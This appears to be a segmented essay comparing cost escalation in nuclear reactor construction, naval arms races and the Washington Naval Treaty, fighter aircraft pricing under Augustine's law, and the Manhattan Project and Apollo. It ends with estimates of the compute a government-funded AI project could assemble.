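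France's state utility, EDF, kept the costs of individual reactors secret, so Grubler estimated them from national construction spending in each year, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls. Grubler used the reactors' start and completion dates to work out how much capacity was under construction each year, then divided the spending by that capacity to get a cost per kilowatt. In 1998 francs, this cost rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors. The final figure is about 3.5 times the first, or between 3 and 4.2 times under Grubler's alternative assumptions.

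| French series | Reactor size | Number built | Construction period | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
| N4 | 1,500 MW | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

EDF had moved to larger reactors mainly to save money, but the building sites became more complex and the work took longer. Grubler also blames the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one, and the slower pace of orders after 1981. Safety improvements probably played only a small part. In the programme's early years, EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, refused to let engineers change a series once construction was under way. They had to save their ideas for the next series.

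### Do reactors always become more expensive?

The journal version of Grubler's study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls the French case "negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose as builders gained experience. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus objected in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that such work had focused almost exclusively on two countries in the 1970s and 1980s and covered only about a quarter of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. They gathered costs for 349 reactors and concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

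*Not Dead Yet*, part of the Breakthrough Institute's campaign for nuclear power, cites Lovering and colleagues' work as showing that costs in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India had been fairly stable. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that the study's own graphs show rising costs in almost every country from the 1970s onwards. The two sides disagree partly about when to start measuring. Costs fell in the 1950s and 1960s, but many of the reactors built then were demonstration plants of a few dozen megawatts, so they are a poor guide to building one of 1,000 MW.

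They also disagree about the French data. Lovering and colleagues relied on national audit office figures that left out €10 billion of engineering and labour. Adding that back would raise the total from €73 billion to €83 billion, but it would change the trend only if the missing costs grew faster or slower than the rest. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque used the audit office's figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that earlier studies had overstated the French increase. Larger reactors still cost more, but builders learned to reduce costs within a series of the same size and type.

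*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that, in five decades of US data, later plants using an existing design cost more than the first one. US builders may have had less opportunity and less reason to learn from earlier plants than the French utility EDF, which ordered reactors in batches and managed construction with its own engineers. In the United States, many separate utilities hired contractors, so the contractor for one plant might not build the next. The contracts often covered whatever the work cost, which gave contractors little reason to save money.

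South Korea is the best evidence that reactor costs don't inevitably rise, since it is the only country in Lovering and colleagues' data where they fell in the modern era. The Breakthrough Institute credits long runs of mature designs, which fits the learning seen within each French reactor series. However, the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody has independently audited them. Overall, the evidence suggests that repeating a design can make reactors cheaper if the same organisation keeps building them, but that changing the design and increasing its size tend to undo the savings.

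### What a delay costs

Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and incurred no interest. This makes reactors easier to compare, but Koomey and colleagues object that it leaves out interest, one of the main costs of building slowly. A utility has to borrow from the start and earns nothing from the plant until it opens.

Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $1,000 per kilowatt. Its owner spends equal amounts in the middle of each year, borrows all the money, and pays the accumulated interest at the end:

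final cost = (overnight cost ÷ years) × (1 + r)^½ × ((1 + r)^years − 1) ÷ r

Here r is the annual interest rate.

| | 5% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to build | $1,132 | $1,345 |
| Ten years to build | $1,289 | $1,857 |

Doubling the construction time adds $157 at the lower rate and $512 at the higher one. A slow project at a high rate costs 64% more than a quick one at a low rate, even though the overnight cost is the same. Inflation usually accounts for part of a high interest rate, so the real increase is smaller, but the owner still has to raise the money.

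American reactors took nine years on average to build, and French ones a little over six. EDF reported about €23 billion of interest during construction, 28% of the corrected overnight cost of its programme.

### Regulated returns and a record default

Private companies with local monopolies sold most of America's electricity. Regulators set their prices to cover their costs and a return on the money they had invested:

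allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + permitted return × capital invested

While the return that regulators allowed exceeded the cost of borrowing, a utility could increase its profit by building another plant, and customers carried much of the risk. In 1966 utilities' return on their shareholders' money was about 6.5 percentage points higher than the yield on bonds. By 1980 it was 3.8 points lower, so expansion was no longer profitable.

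Long construction times had also committed utilities to old forecasts. A utility that planned for demand to grow 6.2% a year would expect to need 82% more capacity in ten years. If demand grew by only 1.2% a year, it would need 13% more. American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors but completed only about half of them, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Utilities had already made 40% of their cancellations by the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. People often blame the accident for the cancellations, and it did lead to stricter rules and longer construction.

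The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities in Washington State, had five reactors under construction by 1975. To pay for the last two, it needed other utilities in the region to guarantee its bonds, but many hesitated. According to Financial History (2022), the head of the federal agency that supplied much of their power warned in June 1976 that the agency might not be able to meet their needs by mid-1983. Utilities then signed contracts that required them to pay even if the reactors never produced electricity.

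After years of cost overruns, the consortium cancelled both reactors in 1982. In April 1983 officials reached a tentative rescue agreement, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) described final approval as unlikely. In June the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had never had legal authority to sign the contracts. The utilities stopped paying, and the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Bondholders eventually recovered about ten cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (1988) called the default the largest on publicly issued securities in the country's history.

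The lenders had relied on the utilities' guarantees because an unfinished reactor produced no revenue, but the guarantees failed just when the lenders needed them. The default came too late to explain why the boom ended, because demand had slowed a decade earlier and the consortium had already abandoned the two reactors.

### Did state ownership keep France building?

France misjudged demand too. In 1973 its planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), but it used 430. EDF went on ordering five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s its debt was nearly twice its annual revenue. The government reduced new orders gradually and spread out construction to preserve jobs and skills. France exported surplus electricity or used it to heat homes.

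State ownership therefore probably kept France building reactors for several years longer than it otherwise would have. EDF could borrow on favourable terms, had a national monopoly, and answered to a government that wanted an independent nuclear industry. The government's wish for a fully French design also helped make the last reactors so expensive.

EDF could keep building because it had a whole country's customers and the state's backing. Public ownership alone was not enough, since the Washington consortium was also public, but its members were local utilities with limited powers and few customers. Even EDF stopped when it had far more capacity than France needed, and after the four N4 reactors it did not begin another in France until December 2007.

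## Battleships and combat aircraft, ended by treaty or bought in smaller numbers

Utilities could estimate how much electricity their customers would want, but the needs of a navy or an air force depend on what its rivals build. Each side's new weapon gives the other a reason to buy a better one, and costs can climb for as long as taxpayers accept them. The costs of battleships and fighter aircraft both followed this pattern. Governments stopped the rise in battleship costs with a treaty in 1922, and have coped with the rising cost of fighters by buying fewer of them.

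### The dreadnought race

According to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), Britain had 39 first-rate capital ships (the largest and most heavily armed warships) in 1898, and Germany had eight. Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, hoped it would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal empire, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015).

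HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, made every earlier battleship obsolete. Britain lost the most because it owned the most earlier battleships. Sandhaus observes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design eliminated Britain's existing advantage. From 1906 to 1915, Britain's fleet of capital ships averaged only 1.66 times the size of Germany's.

Dreadnought displaced about 18,000 tons and cost about £1.8 million. HMS Hood, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons and cost just over £6 million with its guns, ammunition and stores, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1919). Displacement grew by about 6% a year and cost by 9%. But British prices more than doubled over the same period, while the cost per ton rose by less than half, from £100 to £146, so after inflation the whole increase came from building bigger ships.

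The Royal Navy's budget grew from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914, an average of 5.4% a year. By Skold's figures, it rose from 1.2% of Britain's national product to just over 2%, and defence as a whole took 41% of government spending in 1913. Britain was still well below a spending ceiling. It raised taxes, held the army's budget almost flat after the Boer War, and reduced its national debt from 34% of national product to 28%.

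Germany reached its spending limit before Britain did. Its governments found it hard to raise new taxes, and critics wanted the money for the army. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Bönker considers the race decided almost as soon as it began. Several rounds of arms talks failed because neither side would accept a disadvantage, and the race slowed without an agreement when Germany fell behind in spending.

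### Why three navies agreed to stop

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan began a new naval race. President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 to add more than 50 major ships to the American fleet, according to the U.S. Navy. Japan planned a force of 16 modern capital ships. In August 1921 Britain's Admiralty defended plans for four improved versions of HMS Hood with 16-inch guns, according to the press report *Naval Estimates*. Each would have displaced around 48,000 tons.

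The cost strained Japan most. The naval historian John Maurer writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. That is an increase of 34% a year, some of it due to inflation. At that rate, the navy would have taken up the entire national budget in under four years if the total had stayed fixed. The navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that "we cannot proceed at the current pace."

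Britain's economy shrank by almost 10% in 1921, and newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, also feared that the United States would respond to a naval race by demanding harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt. The United States could best afford to build warships, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for a conference to reduce naval spending. President Warren Harding had wanted the ships and now hoped either to get an agreement or to blame its failure on the other countries.

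US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships that each country should scrap or stop building. By mid-December, members of Parliament were asking what it would cost to cancel Britain's four new ships (Hansard, 1921).

### What the Washington treaty limited

The conference's naval treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships and aircraft carriers. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. Dividing a country's capital-ship total by 35,000 gives the number of full-sized battleships it could own. The limits are from *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States.

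| | Capital ships (tons) | Full-sized battleships | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

Japan had asked for a limit of 70% of American strength and accepted 60%. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

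The treaty also banned work on new capital ships for ten years, except that Britain could build two ships within the new limits, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. After that, a country could generally replace a ship only when it was twenty years old. Replacing fifteen ships every twenty years means building three every four years. Hansard (1925) gives the price of the latest British battleship as about £7 million, so Britain could expect to spend roughly £5 million a year on replacements, about a tenth of its 1914 naval budget.

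The size limit did not hold down the price of a ship. According to the same parliamentary answer, the price of a ship like Hood was about £6 million, so Britain was paying £1 million more for a smaller ship. The new battleship cost at least £200 a ton, 37% more per ton than a ship like Hood at the same date.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's planned weight and dimensions. Rivals could check much of this, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could also see whether old ships were gone, since the treaty required owners to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. A new ship's weight was harder to verify from outside. Still, counting battleships was far easier than counting calculations would be under the proposals to limit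 the pace of AI by law or agreement.

### How the competition moved and the system ended

The Naval History and Heritage Command notes in *Washington Naval Treaty* that the treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the maximum size. At 1925 prices, Britain could buy three and a half light cruisers for the price of a battleship. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Their *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

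Japan's naval leaders resented the limits, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. A second London conference failed to keep Japan in the treaty system. The historian Stephen Pelz, whom the U.S. Naval Institute cites, saw that failure as the start of the naval race that led to Pearl Harbor. Japan then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, which far exceeded the old size limit.

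Cost had helped persuade Japan to negotiate in 1921, but it was not enough to keep Japan in the treaty. Takahashi Korekiyo, who as prime minister had welcomed the Washington treaty, was finance minister in the 1930s and still argued that the country could not afford a naval race. Rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Japan no longer had politicians who could overrule their admirals, and the treaty had depended on such politicians.

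The treaty's effect is hard to separate from the recession's. Parliaments were already refusing money in 1921, and Britain might have cancelled its four ships anyway. But each government would have found it much harder to stop building while its rivals were completing their ships. Hood remained the largest capital ship in service for about twenty years, which suggests that the treaty, and not only a temporary shortage of money, limited the size of ships.

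### Augustine's law

Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Pentagon official, plotted the prices of US combat aircraft from 1910 onwards and found that they quadrupled every ten years, or grew 15% a year. In 1979 he extended the line and joked that in 2054 "the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft." This prediction became known as Augustine's law.

The date follows from the formula for the time a growing cost takes to reach its limit. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, reconstructed the assumptions from Augustine's charts. They imply that a fighter cost about $27 million in 1980, or one five-thousandth of a defence budget of $134 billion. Augustine had the budget growing by 2.5% a year:

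years left = ln 5,000 ÷ ln (1.15 ÷ 1.025) = 74

On that trend, a fighter would have cost $6.24 billion in 2019, but the actual price was $146 million. Since 1980 the price had risen by only about 4% a year, before adjusting for inflation, and the defence budget had grown much faster than Augustine assumed. The 2019 budget would have bought about 4,700 fighters, slightly fewer than the 5,000 that the 1980 budget would have bought.

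Johnstone estimates costs for Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22 and F-35 fighters, so he has an interest in the answer. But the figures in *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lead to much the same result, even though the paper argues that prices have kept growing rapidly. It describes the law as a tenfold increase every twenty years, or 12% a year. It puts the F-35 at $140 million in 2016, when even the 12% trend would have given $1.7 billion.

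CSIS also cites an official estimate of $300 million each for the Air Force's next crewed fighter, which will replace the F-22. The Air Force chose Boeing in March 2025 to build it. If it enters service around 2030, the price of a new fighter will have grown by about 5% a year since 1980. US defence funding for the 2026 fiscal year will total $998.3 billion if Congress grants the full request, according to the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste. That would buy about 3,300 of the new fighters, so the forecast for 2054 is far from coming true.

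### What made fighters more expensive

Augustine thought that an aircraft's price was more closely related to its date than to its speed, weight or any other technical quality. *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* tested this on 17 fighter and attack aircraft that entered service between 1950 and 1980. Eskew adjusted for inflation and compared the cost of the hundredth aircraft of each type, because factories become more efficient as they build more. These adjustments lowered the estimate of cost growth from 15% a year to 5%. Accounting for weight, speed and the number built each year lowered it further, to 3.3%.

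Most of the original 15% was therefore inflation, and part of the rest came from improvements to the aircraft. A 10% increase in weight raised the price by about 7%, and a 10% increase in top speed raised it by about 6%. Doubling the annual production rate cut the price by about a quarter. Eskew had no measure of electronics or manoeuvrability, so the remaining 3.3% probably includes further improvements in capability.

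Johnstone extended the comparison to 23 aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. For each generation, the table shows his estimated price in 2018 dollars for a fighter weighing 30,000 pounds, and the average annual production of a type when its hundredth aircraft was delivered. The performance score, from an older Pentagon-era study, combines speed, range, payload and other qualities. The last column is price multiplied by production.

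| Generation | Typical period | Price | Performance score | Built per year | Yearly cost of a type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1945–1955 | $12.0 million | 3.9 | 510 | $6.1 billion |
| Second | 1955–1960 | $21.2 million | 9.6 | 125 | $2.7 billion |
| Third | 1960–1970 | $27.4 million | 13.4 | 110 | $3.0 billion |
| Fourth | 1970–1990 | $50.7 million | 20.2 | 78 | $4.0 billion |
| 4.5 | 1990–2000 | $80.3 million | – | 39 | $3.1 billion |
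| Fifth | since 2000 | $113.2 million | – | 33 | $3.7 billion |

From the first generation to the fourth, the price rose 4.2-fold and the performance score 5.2-fold. By this measure a dollar bought slightly more performance, although the scores are for real aircraft of different weights. The scores also compare every aircraft with the same 1960s fighter, but an air force has to fight its rivals' current aircraft. Those have improved too, so much of the extra performance may only have kept the air force even with its rivals.

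Building fewer aircraft may explain some of the price rise. Eskew estimates that the fall in production from the fourth generation to the fifth would raise the price by about 40%, but in Johnstone's figures the price rose by 123%. The research organisation RAND also rejected smaller orders as the main explanation, according to the journalist Sandra Erwin. The costs of labour and most materials had risen roughly in line with inflation, except for special metals and avionics (the aircraft's electronics).

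RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) separates economy-wide causes from customer-driven ones. The causes it identifies include demand for stealth (making aircraft hard to detect by radar) and lighter airframes, and regulations that protect American industry, workers and the environment. RAND found that prices rose faster than inflation for every type of military aircraft, including trainers and cargo planes. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) puts the increases RAND found at 7% to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation. That is faster than Johnstone's 4% for fighters since 1980, but the two studies cover different aircraft and periods.

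### Paying more for each by buying fewer

Since the second generation of fighters, yearly spending on producing a typical model has stayed between about $3 billion and $4 billion, while the price of each aircraft has risen more than fivefold. Buyers absorbed the increase by ordering fewer. Navies bound by the Washington treaty could not have made a similar trade by replacing several battleships with one much larger ship, because the treaty limited the size of each ship as well as total tonnage.

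An air force can choose to buy fewer, more expensive aircraft without a rival's agreement or outside inspection. The best aircraft keeps improving and the record price keeps rising, but total spending need not grow. The treaty, by contrast, stopped the best battleships from getting any larger, and designs jumped in size again when the limits lapsed. Total spending could look flat in both cases.

The Pentagon bought 193 fighters in the lean year of 1975, 300 at the height of the Reagan build-up in 1985, and 66 in 2005. It planned to buy 86 in 2025, CSIS reports. Purchases therefore fell by 1.6% a year from 1975 to 2025, and at that rate they would take centuries to reach one aircraft a year. The fleet would stop being militarily useful much sooner, since an aircraft can only be in one place at a time and a small fleet cannot replace its losses.

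Cutting an aircraft order saves proportionally less money, because development costs the same however many are built. The Air Force originally wanted 750 F-22s and got 187, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral*. For a hypothetical aircraft that costs $30 billion to develop and $150 million each to build, development adds $40 million to the cost of each aircraft in an order of 750 and $160 million in an order of 187. Cancelling three-quarters of the aircraft therefore saves only 59% of the money, and the higher cost of each one becomes an argument for cancelling more.

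Sharing a design among several services is supposed to prevent this by spreading development costs over a larger order. The Air Force, Navy and Marines share the F-35 but wanted very different things from it, including vertical landing for the Marines. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, RAND found that the savings from joint programmes do not make up for the cost of this complexity, and estimated that the three versions of the F-35 had only about 40% in common. A chip factory can much more easily share its machines among customers with different designs.

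### Fewer firms

After the Cold War, the US government cut spending on new weapons by more than 45% within a few years, according to the Hoover Institution. In 1993 Pentagon officials told industry leaders over dinner that there would not be enough work for all of them. Firms then merged, and Augustine led Martin Marietta into the merger that created Lockheed Martin in 1995. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors (firms that sell complete systems to the government) had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. The number making fixed-wing aircraft had fallen from eight to three.

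When mergers reduce eight firms to three, each gets 2.7 times as much work on average if total orders stay the same. But fighter orders had fallen from 300 in 1985 to 24 in 1995, so the mergers mainly helped the survivors stay in business. Chip makers also merged or dropped out, but the remaining ones could pay for their next factories by selling to a growing market, while defence firms still depended on one government's budget. CSIS lists the consolidation of defence firms among the causes of rising prices.

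### A cheaper aircraft that is becoming more expensive

The Air Force now hopes Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed and would fly alongside its fighters, will keep high prices from limiting how many aircraft it can buy. It wants thousands of them at $25 million to $30 million each, about a tenth of the estimated price of the new crewed fighter.

CSIS points to rockets as evidence that such savings are possible. NASA's standard cost model predicted that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 under a normal government programme would cost almost $4 billion. SpaceX spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket. The difference suggests that the way governments buy things accounts for part of the price, though a rocket is only a loose guide to a combat aircraft.

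However, the drones' target price rose roughly tenfold in eight years, from $3 million each in an earlier programme from which they descend. They were meant to be a cheap alternative, but each is now expected to cost about as much as Augustine's crewed fighter did in 1980, before adjusting for inflation.

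## The Manhattan Project and Apollo, public programmes with an end in view

A government can spend heavily on a single goal and stop once it is achieved, whereas an arms race has no natural end. The best-known examples of such spending are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. People who ask how much a state might spend on AI usually start from these two. Each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, although some published figures are twice as high.

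### What each programme cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 and Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which draws on NASA's original budget documents, gives $25.8 billion for Apollo. That total includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads, which probably explains most of the gap.

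| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | All of NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year | 1944 | 1966 | 1966 |
| Spending in that year | $0.9–1 billion | $3.0 billion | about $6 billion |
| The same in 2025 dollars | about $17 billion | about $30 billion | about $59 billion |
| Share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7–0.8% |
| Total cost | about $2 billion | $25.8 billion | $49.4 billion |
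| The same in 2025 dollars | about $36 billion | $309 billion | $584 billion |

The totals for Apollo and NASA use NASA's own price index, which has risen faster than the consumer prices behind the other conversions.

The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's peak year at 1946, while the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it at 1944. The project's peak-year shares, 1% of the federal budget and 0.4% of GDP, suggest 1944 because they imply a budget of about 40% of GDP. Monthly figures in FRED's *Federal Budget Expenditures, Total for United States* add up to $97 billion for 1944, or 43% of that year's GDP of $224 billion. By 1946 the war was over and the budget had shrunk. Applying the two shares to 1944 gives peak spending of $0.9 billion to $1 billion.

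### Why published shares differ by a factor of two

In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP. That figure divides several years of spending by one year's GDP, although he describes all the figures in the comparison as peak single-year spending. The $36 billion he lists for the project is its entire cost in 2025 dollars, or about $2 billion at the time, which is 0.9% of the 1945 GDP of $228 billion.

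Estimates for Apollo differ because some count the whole of NASA. Tunguz puts Apollo at 0.7% of GDP and $59 billion in 1966. That is about $6 billion at 1966 prices, twice what Apollo received. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spending is the largest non-war project in human history* (2026) says Apollo peaked at 4.4% of federal spending, which is NASA's share. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, also use NASA's share, 0.8% of GDP by their estimate, but label it correctly.

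The narrower share better measures what one goal cost, though some of NASA's other work also served the Moon landing. Including the Gemini flights and the robotic lunar probes, the lunar effort cost $28 billion, 57% of NASA's spending in those years.

### A secret budget and a presidential deadline

President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was fifteen times as large, though it covered two more years. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after its estimated cost had grown to only 2.5 times the original figure, but hardly any members knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and the Secretary of War discouraged them from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what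 the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check".

The war budget also made the project easy to hide. At the 1944 rate, the federal government spent $2.2 billion, the project's cost, about every eight days. The Brookings Institution calculates that the United States spent three times as much on tanks as on the project.

Labour and materials were scarcer than money. Berg and Ho note that the project had an AAA priority rating, which put its orders ahead of others. In 1943 it used more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel, according to an estimate in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Its managers also accepted waste to save time. They did not know which bomb fuel they could produce in time, so they built plants for both uranium and plutonium, and used several methods to enrich the uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan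 Project*, the project skipped the small pilot plant in which a manufacturer normally tests a new process, and its operators put up with shutdowns and constant repairs during trial runs.

Apollo was public from the start. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and President John F. Kennedy asked NASA whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. NASA had been studying a crewed landing since 1959 and could quickly answer yes. Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline, and Congress began funding the programme that year. Everyone would be able to see whether it succeeded, and a delay might have meant losing to the Soviet Union.

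NASA's current lunar programme, Artemis, shows how much the rivalry mattered. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing. By the first attempt to launch an Artemis crew, NASA had spent about $105 billion on the programme and its rocket and capsule, according to The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending*.

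### Why spending peaked before the goal

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked in June 1944 (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013), thirteen months before the first bomb test. By then the project had built much of its plant. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that 73% of the money spent up to the end of 1945 went on plant and 27% on operations. Factories for bomb fuel took about 80% of the total, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%.

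Apollo's spending followed a similar path over a longer period. Apollo11Space's *The True Cost of Reaching the Moon* gives rough figures of more than $3 billion a year from 1964 to 1966, between $2 billion and $3 billion a year from 1967 to 1969, and a decline from $2 billion after that. NASA landed the first crew in July 1969, three years after the peak. Rockets and spacecraft accounted for two-thirds of Apollo's cost, and engineers had to design, test and build them before anyone could land. Flying them was cheaper, so the other five landings added little to the total. Dreier counts $290 billion spent up to the first landing, which is 94% of the total if that figure covers Apollo alone, or 86% if it also covers Gemini and the robotic probes.

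A falling budget did not mean that either programme was failing. If a government project to build a particular AI system followed this pattern, its spending would start to fall a year or more before anyone knew whether the system worked.

However, engineering explains only the fall in Apollo's own budget, not the fall in NASA's. To keep NASA's budget steady, Congress would have had to begin funding another programme of similar size in the late 1960s, and it did not.

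### After the bomb and after the Moon

The government still wanted nuclear weapons after 1945. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's plants, which could keep producing. The first four bombs had cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but most of that went on building the plants, so later bombs could be much cheaper.

Total spending still rose. The Brookings Institution's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts it at $5.481 trillion in 1996 dollars. From 1946 onwards, that is about $107 billion a year, or roughly five Manhattan Projects annually. The total is about 11% of the $51.6 trillion that the government committed for all purposes in those years, according to the Brookings Institution's *U.S. Government Historical Obligations by Function, 1940-1996* (1998). Much of the increase came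 because the task widened. Wellerstein notes that most of the Cold War money went on delivery systems, such as missiles and bombers, whereas the Manhattan Project had needed only some modified B-29s, which the Army Air Forces paid for.

Apollo had no such successor. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA wrote that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it. The agency's budget had already fallen steeply from its peak, and it levelled off in the 1970s. The space journalist Leonard David reported that NASA received $21.5 billion in total in 2019, less than the inflation-adjusted average of $24 billion a year for Apollo alone. NASA's share of federal spending in 2019 was about 0.5%, around a ninth of its share in 1966.

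### An AI project on the same scale

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked how much computing the US government could assemble if it spent as large a share of GDP on AI. They worked out that 0.4% of GDP was $122 billion a year and 0.8% was $244 billion. Taking the larger sum, they assumed that the project would spend it every year for three years and then use all the chips for one training run of 100 days:

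training compute = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips improving by a factor of 1.3 a year. A dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their peak speed, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles their output.

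Their other method assumes that the government takes over most of the country's AI chips. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers and estimated a total equivalent to 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the results of the two methods. It is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and, they estimate, around two years ahead of the existing trend.

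The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not expect this demand to stop the project. Developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim power and equipment under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

Halving the budget to 0.4% of GDP would halve the first method's estimate, to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so this difference amounts to only five months of growth. The twofold difference between the published shares therefore matters much less than Berg and Ho's other assumptions.

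They assumed political support and ample money, and did not predict that a project would happen. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start one while cutting off its supply of chips. Buying so many chips would also raise their price. And a developer would normally run a series of smaller experiments before a training run this large, which takes time that more money can't easily shorten.

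### When private spending is larger

Private companies now spend more than this hypothetical project would. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected about $650 billion of combined capital spending that year. That is 2.7 times Berg and Ho's larger budget and about 2% of US GDP, although some of it pays for data centres abroad and for purposes other than AI.

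Comparisons in dollars make the gap between AI and Apollo spending look even wider, because the economy has grown so much since the 1960s. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013 with $250 billion to $300 billion for Apollo. But in *Project Apollo 1960*, a dataset for the Planetary Society, Dreier calculates that a programme taking the same share of the economy in 2020 as Apollo did in its day would have cost $655 billion.

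Even so, nobody has assembled close to 27 million H100s in one place. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The companies divide their money among rival projects and use much of their computing to serve customers. A government could still speed up the largest training runs by concentrating resources, even without adding money. Berg and Ho estimated that merging the country's AI computing would give the largest project four to five times as much, about a year of growth at the recent pace.

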